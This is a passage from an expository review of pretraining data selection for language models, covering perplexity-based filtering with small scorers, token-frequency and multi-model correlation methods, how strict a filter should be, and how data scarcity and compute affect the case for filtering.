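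The scorer does not need to finish training, however. After it had trained on about 1 billion tokens, it hardly mattered which part of its ranking the team kept. After about 4 billion tokens, the results resembled those from fully trained scorers, where keeping the middle of the ranking worked best and keeping the bottom worked worst.

### The algorithm with a 125-million-parameter scorer

Ankner and colleagues, who include Marion, took up the question of small scorers directly. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The procedure has five steps:

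1. Split the corpus at random into two parts.
2. Train a reference model from scratch on one part. Theirs had 125 million parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens.
3. Compute the reference model's perplexity on every document in the other part.
4. Convert each perplexity to a percentile and keep the documents whose percentiles fall within a chosen band. At a selection rate of 50%, low selection keeps percentiles 0 to 50, middle selection keeps 25 to 75, and high selection keeps 50 to 100.
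5. Train the final model from scratch on the documents kept.

The split prevents the scorer from rating text it has trained on. It also prevents the final model from training on the scorer's part of the corpus, which is a serious loss only if text is scarce.

The team tested the method on two corpora, the Pile and Dolma. The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, code and legal text, and about 16% of it is general web text, while Dolma is about 81% Common Crawl. The team trained final models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the most from a fixed compute budget.

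They judged the models on 33 question-answering tasks. Because guessing earns more on some tasks than others, they rescaled each accuracy as

normalised accuracy = (a − r) / (1 − r)

where a is the model's accuracy and r is the accuracy expected from random guessing. A model that gets 40% on a four-choice test therefore scores (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, or 20 points. The table gives the average over five categories of task. The last column shows how many times fewer training steps the filtered model needed to match the final score of the unfiltered one.

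| Corpus and final model | Band kept | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gain | Step reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pile, 1 billion | High | 13.73 | 15.62 | 1.89 | 1.31× |
| Pile, 3 billion | High | 18.63 | 20.67 | 2.04 | 1.45× |
| Dolma, 1 billion | Middle | 13.84 | 15.35 | 1.51 | 1.29× |
| Dolma, 3 billion | Middle | 19.20 | 19.79 | 0.59 | 1.14× |

All four filtered models did better on average, so a model with 125 million parameters can select useful text for a model about 24 times its size. The best perplexity band differed between the corpora, and a band that improved results on one could worsen them on the other.

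The results for the 3-billion-parameter models are more reliable than those for the 1-billion-parameter models. The team chose the bands by trying several at 1 billion parameters and comparing the models' scores on the same tasks, so the gains at that size are partly luck. They then used the chosen bands unchanged at 3 billion parameters. The gain held up on the Pile but shrank by more than half on Dolma, which is closer to the web text that developers usually filter.

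Longer training also reduced the gain, especially on Dolma. When the team trained 1-billion-parameter models on 130 billion tokens, five times as many as before, the improvement fell from 1.51 points to 0.84 on Dolma, but only from 1.89 to 1.74 on the Pile. Developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so the Dolma result suggests that the filter might help these models less.

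In all four comparisons, the averages combine gains in world knowledge, common sense and language understanding with a loss in symbolic problem solving. The largest drop was from 4.88 to 2.91 points, for the 3-billion-parameter model on the Pile. The filter had cut the share of code and scientific papers in the training text, which may be the reason.

Training and running the scorer takes compute, which offsets part of the saving from fewer training steps. By standard estimates, this overhead is about 15% to 20% of the compute used to train a 1-billion-parameter model on unfiltered data. The shorter training saves 22% to 24%, so the net saving is small. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the overhead is only about 4%, while the shorter training saves 12% on Dolma and 31% on the Pile. Reusing a scorer can also lower the overhead for later models.

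### Why test perplexity penalises filtering

Ankner and colleagues also measured the final model's perplexity on held-out text from the raw pool, the metric Marion and colleagues had relied on. For the 1-billion-parameter models, filtering worsened this perplexity while improving the task scores.

| Corpus | Test perplexity, unfiltered | Test perplexity, filtered | Task average, unfiltered | Task average, filtered |
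| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pile | 7.83 | 8.51 | 13.73 | 15.62 |
| Dolma | 13.53 | 14.33 | 13.84 | 15.35 |

The filtered models were 8.7% and 5.9% worse at predicting the raw pool, but better at the tasks.

The explanation is that a test set drawn from the raw pool contains the kind of text that the filter removed. If the filter keeps a fraction k of the pool, the average loss on the test set is

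L_test = k × L_kept + (1 − k) × L_removed

where L_kept is the loss on test text that the filter would have kept, and L_removed is the loss on the rest. Suppose the filter keeps half the pool, and the unfiltered model has a loss of 2.0 on both halves. The filtered model has seen twice as much of the kept kind of text and none of the other, so its losses might be 1.9 and 2.3. Its average is 2.1, which gives a perplexity of 8.2 instead of 7.4. It looks worse, even though it is better at predicting all the text that the developers wanted to keep.

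A model's loss on a test set is generally lowest when its probabilities match the distribution of the text in that set. If the test set is drawn from the whole pool, training on only a selection of the pool fits the model to a different distribution. Even a perfect spam filter would raise the test loss, because the test set would still contain spam and the filtered model would predict it badly.

If a filter improves test perplexity despite the penalty, as the one using the 52-billion-parameter scorer did, that is some evidence that the selection helped. But a worse test perplexity is only weak evidence that the filter failed.

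Task scores are also biased toward the skills that the 33 tasks measure, and they depend on the choice to weight the five categories equally. But they still reflect what developers want from a model better than its ability to predict a random web page does.

### Whether a small scorer is enough

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Marion and colleagues found that filtering with a small scorer made test perplexity slightly worse than no filtering. Ankner and colleagues found that it made perplexity worse by a larger margin, and they would have had to conclude that their small scorer failed if they had not also evaluated on the 33 tasks.

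Other differences between the experiments may also have helped the small scorer. Marion and colleagues mostly trained final models of 124 million parameters, no bigger than their smallest scorer, and went through a small pool of text many times. Ankner and colleagues trained much larger models and had enough text to avoid repetition in their main experiments.

Neither study settles whether a larger scorer would work better. Ankner and colleagues used only a 125-million-parameter scorer, so they showed that a model of that size can improve on not filtering, but not how much a larger one would add. Marion and colleagues tested several sizes, but the scorers' training data also varied with size, and they judged the results mainly by a measure biased against filtering. A clean test would train scorers of several sizes on the same text and compare the final models on tasks.

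### Scoring documents by token frequency alone

If a scorer with 125 million parameters works, a much simpler one might too. Seo and colleagues scored documents by how common their tokens are, without using a neural network.

The method starts by counting tokens. The frequency p(t) of a token t is its number of occurrences in the corpus divided by the total number of tokens. For each document, the filter then computes two numbers:

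μ = the mean of log p(t) over the document's tokens

σ = the standard deviation of p(t) over the document's tokens

It finds the median of each over the whole corpus and removes the documents furthest from either median until the desired amount of text remains.

The idea is that ordinary prose mixes very common words, such as "the" and "is", with rarer ones that carry the content, in fairly steady proportions. Suppose every common word has a frequency of 1 in 100 and every rare word 1 in 10,000. For a document that is half common and half rare words, the mean of the base-10 log frequencies is −3, and the standard deviation of the raw frequencies is about 0.005. A bare list of product names contains only rare words, so its mean is −4 and its standard deviation is 0. A page of only line breaks, which are also very common tokens, has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0. The filter would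 remove the list and the page of line breaks and keep the prose.

Seo and colleagues call this an approximation of perplexity, and the connection is closer than it may look. The negative of μ is exactly the logarithm of the document's perplexity under a 1-gram model, which predicts every token from its frequency without looking at any context. The relation to an ordinary language model follows from Bayes' rule:

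log P(t | context) = log P(t) + log [ P(context | t) / P(context) ]

The first term on the right is the token's frequency. The second measures how well the token fits what came before it, and the frequency filter drops this term.

The filter therefore ignores word order. Shuffling all the words of an article would leave μ and σ the same (apart from small changes in how the tokenizer splits the text) but would sharply raise a neural model's perplexity. When Seo and colleagues had each method discard the most extreme 10% of documents, nearly half of those that perplexity discarded were also extreme on μ, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Some of the pages that only perplexity caught had a normal balance of common and rare words but made no sense.

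The team compared the filters on a 6.3-billion-token sample of Dolma. Each filter kept about half of the sample, and the team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on each selection. The perplexity scorer had 137 million parameters and followed the recipe from Ankner and colleagues, keeping documents from the middle of the perplexity ranking. The trained models' scores are normalised accuracies on 20 tasks.

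| Skill | No added filter | Perplexity | Token frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World knowledge | 5.52 | 9.98 | 9.53 |
| Common sense | 0.44 | 11.91 | 11.27 |
| Language understanding | 6.14 | 7.34 | 10.31 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 13.22 | 7.91 | 11.13 |
| Reading comprehension | 3.59 | 3.96 | 3.79 |
| Average | 5.78 | 8.22 | 9.20 |

The frequency filter had the highest average, although perplexity was slightly ahead in three of the five categories. The frequency filter also scored higher with final models of 137 million parameters (6.65 to 5.26) and when the team trained on code instead of Dolma (12.03 to 11.21).

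The perplexity column is also an independent replication of the earlier result and gives it qualified support. Perplexity filtering again beat no filtering and hurt symbolic problem solving. But the 2.4-point gain comes almost entirely from common sense, where the unfiltered model scored close to zero. Ankner and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model on Dolma gained less than one point in that category. With 137-million-parameter final models, the overall gain from perplexity filtering was only 0.3 points.

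The perplexity scorer may also have been weaker than necessary. It trained on a 3-billion-token sample, compared with 26 billion tokens in the original experiments. According to the paper, it then scored the whole corpus, including the text it had trained on. A better scorer might have narrowed the one-point gap between the two filters.

The frequency filter took 15 minutes, while the perplexity filter took 216 GPU-hours, including the training of the scorer. Seo and colleagues describe this as a speed-up of more than 1,000 times, and *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the figure. That figure compares elapsed time on CPUs with total GPU-hours. The team ran eight GPUs at once, so the perplexity filter took about 27 hours of elapsed time, roughly 100 times as long as the frequency filter. By either measure, the frequency filter takes so little compute that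 any team considering a neural scorer should try it first. Teams can also count frequencies on a sample, since frequencies from 1% of the corpus identified nearly the same outliers as frequencies from all of it.

Because the medians come from the corpus, the filter treats whatever is common there as normal. When the team added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus, the filter marked nearly all of the Chinese as extreme. Once the Chinese text exceeded 20% of the size of the English, the filter marked about as much of it as random selection would. Seo and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a model cannot learn much Chinese from a few pages. A developer who wants to keep a little text in many languages would have to filter each language separately.

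### Using many models' losses

Perplexity filters use one model's score for each document. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) instead looked at how scores differ between models. They reasoned that if the models that predict a website well also tend to do well on a benchmark, the website's text is probably good training material for that benchmark.

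They ran 90 public language models on text from 9,841 websites and recorded each model's loss in bits per byte. They also collected the models' error rates on benchmarks. For each website j, they computed

γ_j = Σ over pairs k ≠ l of sign(y_k − y_l) × (rank_j(k) − rank_j(l))

where y_k is model k's error on the benchmark and rank_j(k) is the position of its loss on website j among all the models, from lowest to highest. A pair adds to the sum when the model with the higher error also has the higher loss.

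Suppose three models have benchmark errors of 30%, 40% and 50%. If their losses on one website are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 bits per byte, the models rank in the same order on both measures and γ is high. A website with losses of 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 has the same γ, although its text is much harder to predict. If the models with lower errors had higher losses, γ would be negative. The method can therefore select easy or hard text without anyone deciding in advance which band of perplexities is best.

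The mathematical argument assumes that a model's benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of its losses on different websites, plus some noise. The weights are unknown, but γ estimates their order. If none of the weights is negative and a developer samples each website in proportion to its weight, the training loss becomes this weighted sum, so reducing it also reduces the expected benchmark error. In practice, Thrush and colleagues took websites from the highest γ downwards, using each page once, until they had enough text. They then trained a fastText classifier to recognise the chosen text so they could also select individual pages.

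In experiments with 160-million-parameter models and eight benchmarks, the method ranked 1.75 on average among seven approaches (1 is best). Training on unselected text averaged 3.75. The classifier that Li and colleagues found best in their comparison of filters averaged 1.375, but only after the experimenters matched the language of the training text to each benchmark by hand.

Thrush and colleagues then published a plan for larger experiments before running them, which prevents researchers from reporting only the tests that turn out well. With models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, their method beat the same classifier when selecting from raw text, and its advantage grew with model size. It gave no benefit when selecting from a pool that had already been extensively filtered. This was predictable from the correlations, which ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 in the raw pool but only from 0.23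 to 0.33 in the filtered pool, where almost every website looked equally useful.

Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, applied the idea to individual documents. They used only six models, all from the first two generations of Meta's Llama family. For every pair of models, they checked whether the one with better benchmark scores had the lower loss on the document. Six models make 15 pairs, so a document for which this was true of 12 pairs scored 12/15, or 0.8. They scored 900,000 documents and trained a fastText classifier on about 200,000 of the highest-scoring and 200,000 of the lowest-scoring.

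The method was tested by training 1-billion-parameter models on different selections of 30 billion tokens, each taken from a pool of 300 billion that had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated.

| Selection method | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 28.1 |
| Perplexity correlations, whole websites | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity, as in CCNet | 29.1 |
| Perplexity correlations, pages chosen by a classifier | 29.3 |
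| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 31.1 |
| Li and colleagues' classifier | 31.2 |
| Agreement between six models, by document | 33.4 |

The model trained on their selection even beat one trained on all 300 billion tokens, which scored 31.3. But both approaches based on many models use benchmark results to choose the text, so some of their advantage may be specific to the skills that benchmarks measure.

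Shum and colleagues give two reasons why their method worked on a cleaned pool when the earlier one had not. The earlier method selected whole websites, which brings in their bad pages and can exclude a site as useful as Wikipedia because its correlation is only moderate. It also mixed model families, which adds noise because some models respond badly to the wording of a benchmark's questions. In their first trials, selections based on several families did no better than random. However, a mix of 90 models did succeed on raw text, where documents differ more and a noisy measure may suffice.

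### Tests on curated text

The most recent independent test of a perplexity filter also used a heavily curated pool, and the filter did badly. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (*AutoData*, 2026) selected text from ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token corpus that Nvidia had already refined by grouping documents into clusters, scoring them with a model and adjusting the proportions. They kept documents from the middle of the perplexity ranking, as Ankner and colleagues had advised for filtered corpora.

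They trained final models of five sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At every size, the filtered models did worse on held-out text than models trained on a random selection. This alone is weak evidence, because the held-out text came from the same pool and filtered models are expected to do worse on such text. But the filtered models also did worse on the 22 tasks of the CORE benchmark at four of the five sizes. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity filtering scored 25.4 and random selection scored 26.1. The 0.7-point gap is slightly larger than the standard deviation across the three runs of each method (0.5 points for perplexity filtering and 0.6 for random selection).

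The test differed from the original recipe in two important ways. The scorer was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a ready-made model with half a billion parameters, rather than a reference model trained on the same pool. Meng and colleagues also kept only about 2.6% of the documents, while Ankner and colleagues had kept half. A band that narrow around the median contains only documents of almost identical difficulty, and keeping only that band discards nearly all the good text along with the bad.

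The classifier from Li and colleagues also did worse than random selection, on held-out text at all five sizes and on the tasks at four of them. The cause is therefore probably the pool rather than perplexity in particular, because once earlier filters have removed most of the bad text, selecting strictly on any single score mainly reduces variety.

*An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) also concludes that perplexity could not pick out the most useful training samples, in this case for programming tasks. It compared each sample's perplexity with an estimate of its influence on a model's performance in those tasks. For one set of Java problems, samples with low and high perplexity looked more useful than those in the middle, the opposite of what selecting mid-perplexity text assumes. For a set of Python problems, usefulness rose steadily with perplexity.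 The differences were small in every case.

Meng and colleagues found a use for perplexity as one of several signals. They had three large language models write and refine programs for selecting documents, and tested each program by training a small model on its selection. Of the 600 programs, 599 used perplexity, but none relied on a single score. The program that did best on held-out text chose a third of the documents at random to preserve variety. For the rest, it favoured low perplexity mainly in documents with varied wording, because low perplexity combined with repeated phrases usually indicates boilerplate. Its advantage over random selection was small and had disappeared by 1.3 billion parameters.

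## Choosing which scores to keep

Scoring ranks the documents, but someone still has to decide which part of the ranking to keep, and that choice can matter a great deal. Ankner and colleagues trained one model on the half of the Pile with the highest perplexities and another on the half with the lowest. The first scored well above a model trained on unfiltered text, and the second well below.

A team has to choose a band (the bottom, middle or top of the ranking) and a selection rate. It also has to decide whether to set the limits as fixed perplexities or as percentiles, and whether to use the same limits for every language and source.

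### Ten documents and three bands

Suppose a pool contains ten documents, and a reference model trained on the same pool gives them the perplexities in this table. The other columns show which documents each band includes at a selection rate of 50%.

| Document | Perplexity | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cookie notice | 3 | keep | | |
| Software licence | 5 | keep | | |
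| Hotel listing | 9 | keep | keep | |
| Weather report | 13 | keep | keep | |
| Recipe | 18 | keep | keep | |
| News article | 24 | | keep | keep |
| Travel blog | 31 | | keep | keep |
| Chemistry paper | 42 | | | keep |
| Poem | 75 | | | keep |
| Garbled scan | 600 | | | keep |

A document's percentile is the share of the pool with the same or a lower perplexity, so the hotel listing is at the 30th percentile and the travel blog is at the 70th. Middle selection keeps documents between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

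Low selection keeps the boilerplate but drops the news article. High selection keeps the chemistry paper and the poem, but also the garbled scan. Middle selection drops the boilerplate and the scan, but also the paper and the poem. At a selection rate of 20%, it would keep only the recipe and the news article.

### Fixed cut-offs and percentiles

A fixed cut-off of 50 would keep the first eight documents. Suppose the next crawl adds ten more garbled pages, all with perplexities above 600. The cut-off still keeps the same eight, but percentile rules give very different results because the ranking now has twenty entries. Low selection at 50% keeps all ten original documents, including the garbled scan. Middle selection keeps the original documents from the news article upwards, plus five of the new garbled pages. High selection keeps only the new garbled pages.

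With a fixed perplexity cut-off, the amount of text kept depends on the pool. A percentile rule keeps the same share of any pool, so the quality of the kept text varies. This becomes important when a team repeats the filter, because each pass removes the same share of the remaining text, however clean it already is.

Fixed cut-offs have a different weakness, since each applies to only one reference model. *LegalOne* (2026) describes a family of models for Chinese law, made by training existing general models on about 100 billion further tokens. Li, Chen and colleagues removed every document with a perplexity above 30 under Qwen-3-4B-base, a general model with 4 billion parameters, because text above that level was often noisy or unlike what they wanted. A team with another scorer would have to find its own number, for instance by reading samples. *BhashaKritika* combines the two kinds of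 rule by taking a percentile of the scores of known clean text and using the resulting perplexity as a fixed cut-off.

The *LegalOne* corpus mixed web pages, court judgments, textbooks and model-written text, and the team wanted one measure of quality for all of it. A shared cut-off is risky because some kinds of text are naturally easier to predict. If judgments typically score about 6 and questions from the public about 25, a cut-off of 30 removes many reasonable questions but hardly any judgments, even bad ones. *CCNet* avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold for each language, and the Lucie team by setting one for each scanned collection.

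Separate percentiles also have a drawback, since removing the worst third of every source cuts an excellent source as heavily as a terrible one. A single ranking can remove more from the worse source, provided that perplexity is a fair way to compare them.

### Why the best band varies

Before their main experiments, Ankner and colleagues tried all three bands at a 50% selection rate. They then tried two other rates with the best band for each corpus. The scores are averages over their 33 tasks for models with 1 billion parameters.

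| Selection | Pile | Dolma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Low, 50% | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle, 50% | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| High, 50% | 15.62 | 14.52 |
| Best band, 25% | 15.74 | 14.85 |
| Best band, 75% | 14.28 | 14.82 |

Keeping the text with the lowest perplexity did worse than no filter on both Dolma and the Pile. Keeping text with middling perplexity worked best on Dolma but slightly lowered the score on the Pile, where keeping the text with the highest perplexity worked best.

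The band mattered more than the rate. Changing the band moved the Pile score by up to 6.1 points and the Dolma score by 2.4, while changing the rate moved them by 1.5 and 0.5. But the team varied the rate only within the best band, and a stricter rate could make a bad band much worse.

The composition of the two corpora probably explains the difference. The Pile includes code, patents and legal text, which are formulaic and easy to predict. Its perplexities form several peaks, as expected from a mixture of very different sources, so ranking all its documents together largely sorts them by source. Keeping the documents with the highest perplexity nearly doubled the shares of the Pile's two main web sources and cut those of PubMed Central, ArXiv and GitHub by at least two thirds. Many of the test questions concern everyday knowledge and ordinary language, so the extra web text may have helped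 even if the filter didn't pick the better documents within each source.

Dolma is mostly web text already, and its perplexities form one symmetrical peak, so changing the mixture has less to offer. The top of the ranking also probably contains more broken pages. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by filtering each source separately and keeping the proportions fixed. Ankner and colleagues offer no rule for predicting the best band, but they suggest finding it with small models, since the settings they chose at 1 billion parameters also helped at 3 billion.

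The kind of reference model also matters. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) used a KenLM trained on the introductions of Wikipedia articles to score two web corpora, the fairly clean English corpus C4 and the noisier OSCAR. Its benchmark results are averages over 19 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0.

| Corpus and final model | No filter | Lowest 25% | Lowest 50% | Middle 50% |
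| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4, 2.8 billion | 20.9 | 21.0 | 21.3 | not tested |
| C4, 4.2 billion | 22.2 | 25.3 | 24.7 | 24.0 |
| OSCAR, 2.8 billion | 19.4 | 20.1 | not tested | not tested |
| OSCAR, 4.2 billion | 21.4 | 23.3 | not tested | not tested |

With this clean-text reference model, keeping low-perplexity text beat no filter in every comparison, whereas it had failed on both corpora with a same-pool model. This would be expected if low perplexity means "like Wikipedia" with the clean-text model and "easy" with the same-pool model. The evidence that keeping low-perplexity text beats keeping middle-perplexity text here is weak, because it comes from single runs that differ by 0.7 points, and the average for the 4.2-billion-parameter models trained on unfiltered text has a standard error of 1.4.

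Muennighoff and colleagues recommend filtering only noisy corpora. Their results support this at 2.8 billion parameters, where the filter helped on OSCAR and made little difference on C4, the cleaner corpus. But at 4.2 billion parameters, the gain was larger on C4 than on OSCAR.

### Trimming only the ends

Some recent pipelines remove much less. *SynthCoder* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) discarded the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. It fine-tuned two existing models to fill in missing code and used each model to score its own training data, so the two selections differed.

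They reasoned that a model has already learned the code it predicts almost perfectly, and that code with very high perplexity is more often wrong. In the ten-document example, a light trim would remove the cookie notice and the garbled scan but keep the arguable cases.

Light trimming suits a score that is reliable mainly at the extremes, as KenLM scores were on the scanned pages of *Institutional Books*. It may also capture much of the benefit of a deeper cut. On Dolma, Ankner and colleagues gained 0.98 points by removing the outer quarter of the ranking, about two-thirds of the 1.51 points they gained by removing half. However, a team must still score the whole pool to discard little of it.

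Removing low-perplexity text, even lightly, isn't always right. *LegalOne* kept some in every phase of its additional training to stop the models from forgetting what they already knew. The team had no access to the starting models' original training data and assumed that low-perplexity text resembled it. Yu and colleagues discarded the easiest examples for much the same reason that *LegalOne* kept easy text, which is that the model already knew it.

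### When stricter filtering makes models worse

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) tested the assumption that a stricter filter gives better text and that its only drawback is leaving less of it. The paper varied the filter's strictness but kept 40 GB of text at each setting, so stricter settings required filtering more of Common Crawl.

The filter was a quality classifier, not a perplexity filter. Gao trained it to distinguish OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, from unfiltered Common Crawl, in imitation of the filter for GPT-3. Each document got a score s between 0 and 1. Instead of using a hard threshold, the filter drew a random number for each document from a Pareto distribution and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 − s. In the usual software version of that distribution, a document's chance of survival is

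P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−α)

where α sets the strictness. At α = 1, a document with a score of 0 survives half the time. At α = 8, it survives once in 256 times, while a document with a score of 0.9 still has a 47% chance.

Gao tried six filter settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 GB of text selected with each. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Some tasks showed no clear trend. The best setting varied among the others, but the strictest was almost never the best. The filter for GPT-3 had discarded more than any of Gao's settings, about 98.7% of documents.

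Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people select hard on it. The classifier's score is a proxy for quality. A document can score highly because it is good or because it shares superficial features with pages that Reddit users link to, and a strict filter favours both kinds of document.

Suppose that a document's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve with the same spread. The document's expected quality is then half as far above average as its score, so a document that scores 4 above average has an expected quality of 2 above average. Stricter selection therefore still raises expected quality, but only by half as much as it raises the scores. If stricter selection makes results worse, there must be another cause, such as errors that are more extreme than the differences in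 quality, or the loss of some kinds of useful text.

Gao found evidence of such a loss. He trained another classifier to recognise text like BookCorpus2, a collection of books, and applied it to the selections. As the original filter became stricter, the share of book-like text stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60% of the pool, then dropped sharply. A filter that favoured good text in general should have increased that share, since junk pages look nothing like books. The share of text resembling medical abstracts began to drop even earlier. In both cases the text became scarce before accuracy fell on a related task.

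In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested classifier filtering by training models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections, always with enough text to avoid repetition. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally improved as the selection became stricter. The exception was a classifier that used mathematical web pages as its wanted text. Its strictest selection did worse, probably because it was too specialised. Whether stricter selection helps seems to depend on how well the wanted text matches the test.

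The strictest selections often made the models worse at predicting the wanted text, even when accuracy improved. The classifier used for selection favours text that is like the wanted examples and unlike the pool, so strict selection discards the more ordinary text the developers wanted. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters are mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and less useful for finding a tiny perfect subset.

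A clean-text perplexity filter has the same basic weakness as Gao's classifier, because both reward resemblance to one corpus. Gao cites an earlier result in which perplexity-filtered Common Crawl gave worse scores than unfiltered Common Crawl on some tasks. There is less evidence about same-pool filters. On Dolma, with two runs at each rate, the score peaked at a 50% selection rate and was about half a point lower at 25% and 75%. Meng and colleagues kept only about 2.6% of an already refined pool and got worse results than random selection.

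### When text is scarce

A stricter filter usually leaves less text. If the kept text runs out before training ends, the model has to train on it again, and repeated text helps less than new text.

From experiments with more than 400 models, Muennighoff and colleagues derived a formula for how much less:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. The constant R*, estimated from the experiments, is about 15. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7U fresh tokens, but sixteen are worth only 10.5U, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16U.

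Suppose a team has a pool of 100 billion tokens and enough compute to train on 400 billion. The formula gives the following values:

| Share kept | Unique tokens | Passes | Equivalent fresh tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100 billion | 4 | 372 billion |
| 50% | 50 billion | 8 | 330 billion |
| 10% | 10 billion | 40 | 149 billion |

To train a model as well as the unfiltered text does, the kept half has to be about 13% more useful per token. If only the best tenth is kept, it has to be 2.5 times as useful. These figures are rough because the constant comes from one corpus and may differ for filtered text, but they show why a moderate filter can still work when data is too scarce for a strict one.

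Ankner and colleagues tested perplexity filtering when raw text was scarce. They limited the pool so that the unfiltered model would need between half a pass and eight passes over it to finish training. The filtered model had half the text, so it needed twice as many passes. Filtering helped up to two passes for the unfiltered model, or four for the filtered one, but the advantage disappeared beyond that. Filtered text evidently loses its value with repetition about as fast as other text.

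The perplexity results in the table for C4 and OSCAR came from experiments with a less severe shortage of data. The quarter of C4 with the lowest perplexity contained 44 billion tokens, so training the 4.2-billion-parameter model took just under two passes through it.

The limit of about four passes depends on how the model is trained. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites work in which heavy regularisation (penalties that discourage a model from memorising its training text) and averaging the predictions of several models extended the gains from repeated text well beyond the usual point. Better ways of repeating text would reduce the drawbacks of strict filters.

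Longer training can weaken the case for filtering even when there is plenty of text, as it did for Ankner and colleagues on Dolma. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also links bigger compute budgets to looser filters. It estimates the best share of text to keep at different budgets, using a filter that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark tasks. On one pool, the best share rose from 3% to 10% as compute grew. It was roughly proportional to compute to the power 0.14, so ten times the compute meant keeping about 1.4 times as much text. On another pool the exponent was 0.25, which meant keeping about 1.8 times as much. At 10²³ operations, the predicted best shares were 10% for the first pool and 30% for the second. A share that worked for one pool and budget is therefore a poor guide to another.

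### Training without a filter

If more compute favours looser filters, enough compute might favour none. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this with a random sample of Common Crawl containing about 670 million tokens. They created five filtered versions of the sample:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
| --- | --- |
| At least two common English words, such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
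| Removal of documents with much internal repetition | 45.3% |
| English documents only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb rules, which include the three above | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

None of the five used perplexity.

The team trained models of different sizes on the six datasets for different lengths of time, repeating the text, to find the best result each dataset could give regardless of compute. They measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written educational text. All three are cleaner than the raw sample, which should favour the filtered versions.

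The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it overtook all five filtered versions after sufficient training, and larger models reached that point sooner. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss, 3.37. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, still did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the first four filtered versions after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes, and the gap seemed unlikely ever to close. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

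The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, far too few for a large model, so Mohri and colleagues applied it to a larger sample to get 100 million. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

Deliberately adding documents made of random letter strings hurt the small models, but the damage shrank as the models grew. Adding real documents with their words in random order eventually helped. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters had a lower loss when trained on the original sample plus up to several times as much shuffled text than when trained on the sample alone. This is plausible because the shuffled documents were new to the model and still showed which words tend to occur together.

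The proposed explanation is that a large model can learn good and bad text separately, while a small one has to choose. Mohri and colleagues prove this for a much simpler linear model in which each kind of text has its own pattern and the kinds are perfectly distinguishable. With room for r patterns, the model's avoidable error is the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns that don't fit:

avoidable error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

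where the strengths σ run from largest to smallest. Suppose that spam has a strength of 3 and articles a strength of 2. A model with room for one pattern learns the spam and has an error of 4 on account of the articles. Removing the spam reduces that error to zero. A model with room for both has no such error to begin with, so the filter gains nothing.

Text that is wrong but otherwise looks like good text is different, because the model can't tell when to ignore it. A second analysis concerns a model that answers a question by weighing similar examples in its training data. If a share P of those examples, weighted by similarity, support the right answer, filtering lowers the loss by

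gain = −ln( P + (1 − P) × r )

where r is the fraction of contradicting examples that the filter keeps divided by the fraction of supporting examples that it keeps. The filter helps only if r is below 1. With P = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the gain is 0.29. With P = 0.95, the same filter gains only 0.03, because there is little left to correct. A filter that removes more of the supporting examples than of the contradicting ones does harm.

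To see which case applies to Common Crawl, the team searched it for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and used a language model to classify them. Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in every subject. The check was brief, but it suggests that most junk on the web is irrelevant rather than false.

In its boldest result, the team extrapolated to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, but only for the comparison with RefinedWeb. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass on the 670-million-token sample, three on a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten on one of 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, it never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest sample. The team extended these trends by assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the pool. Both methods put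 the crossing point near 10³⁰ operations.

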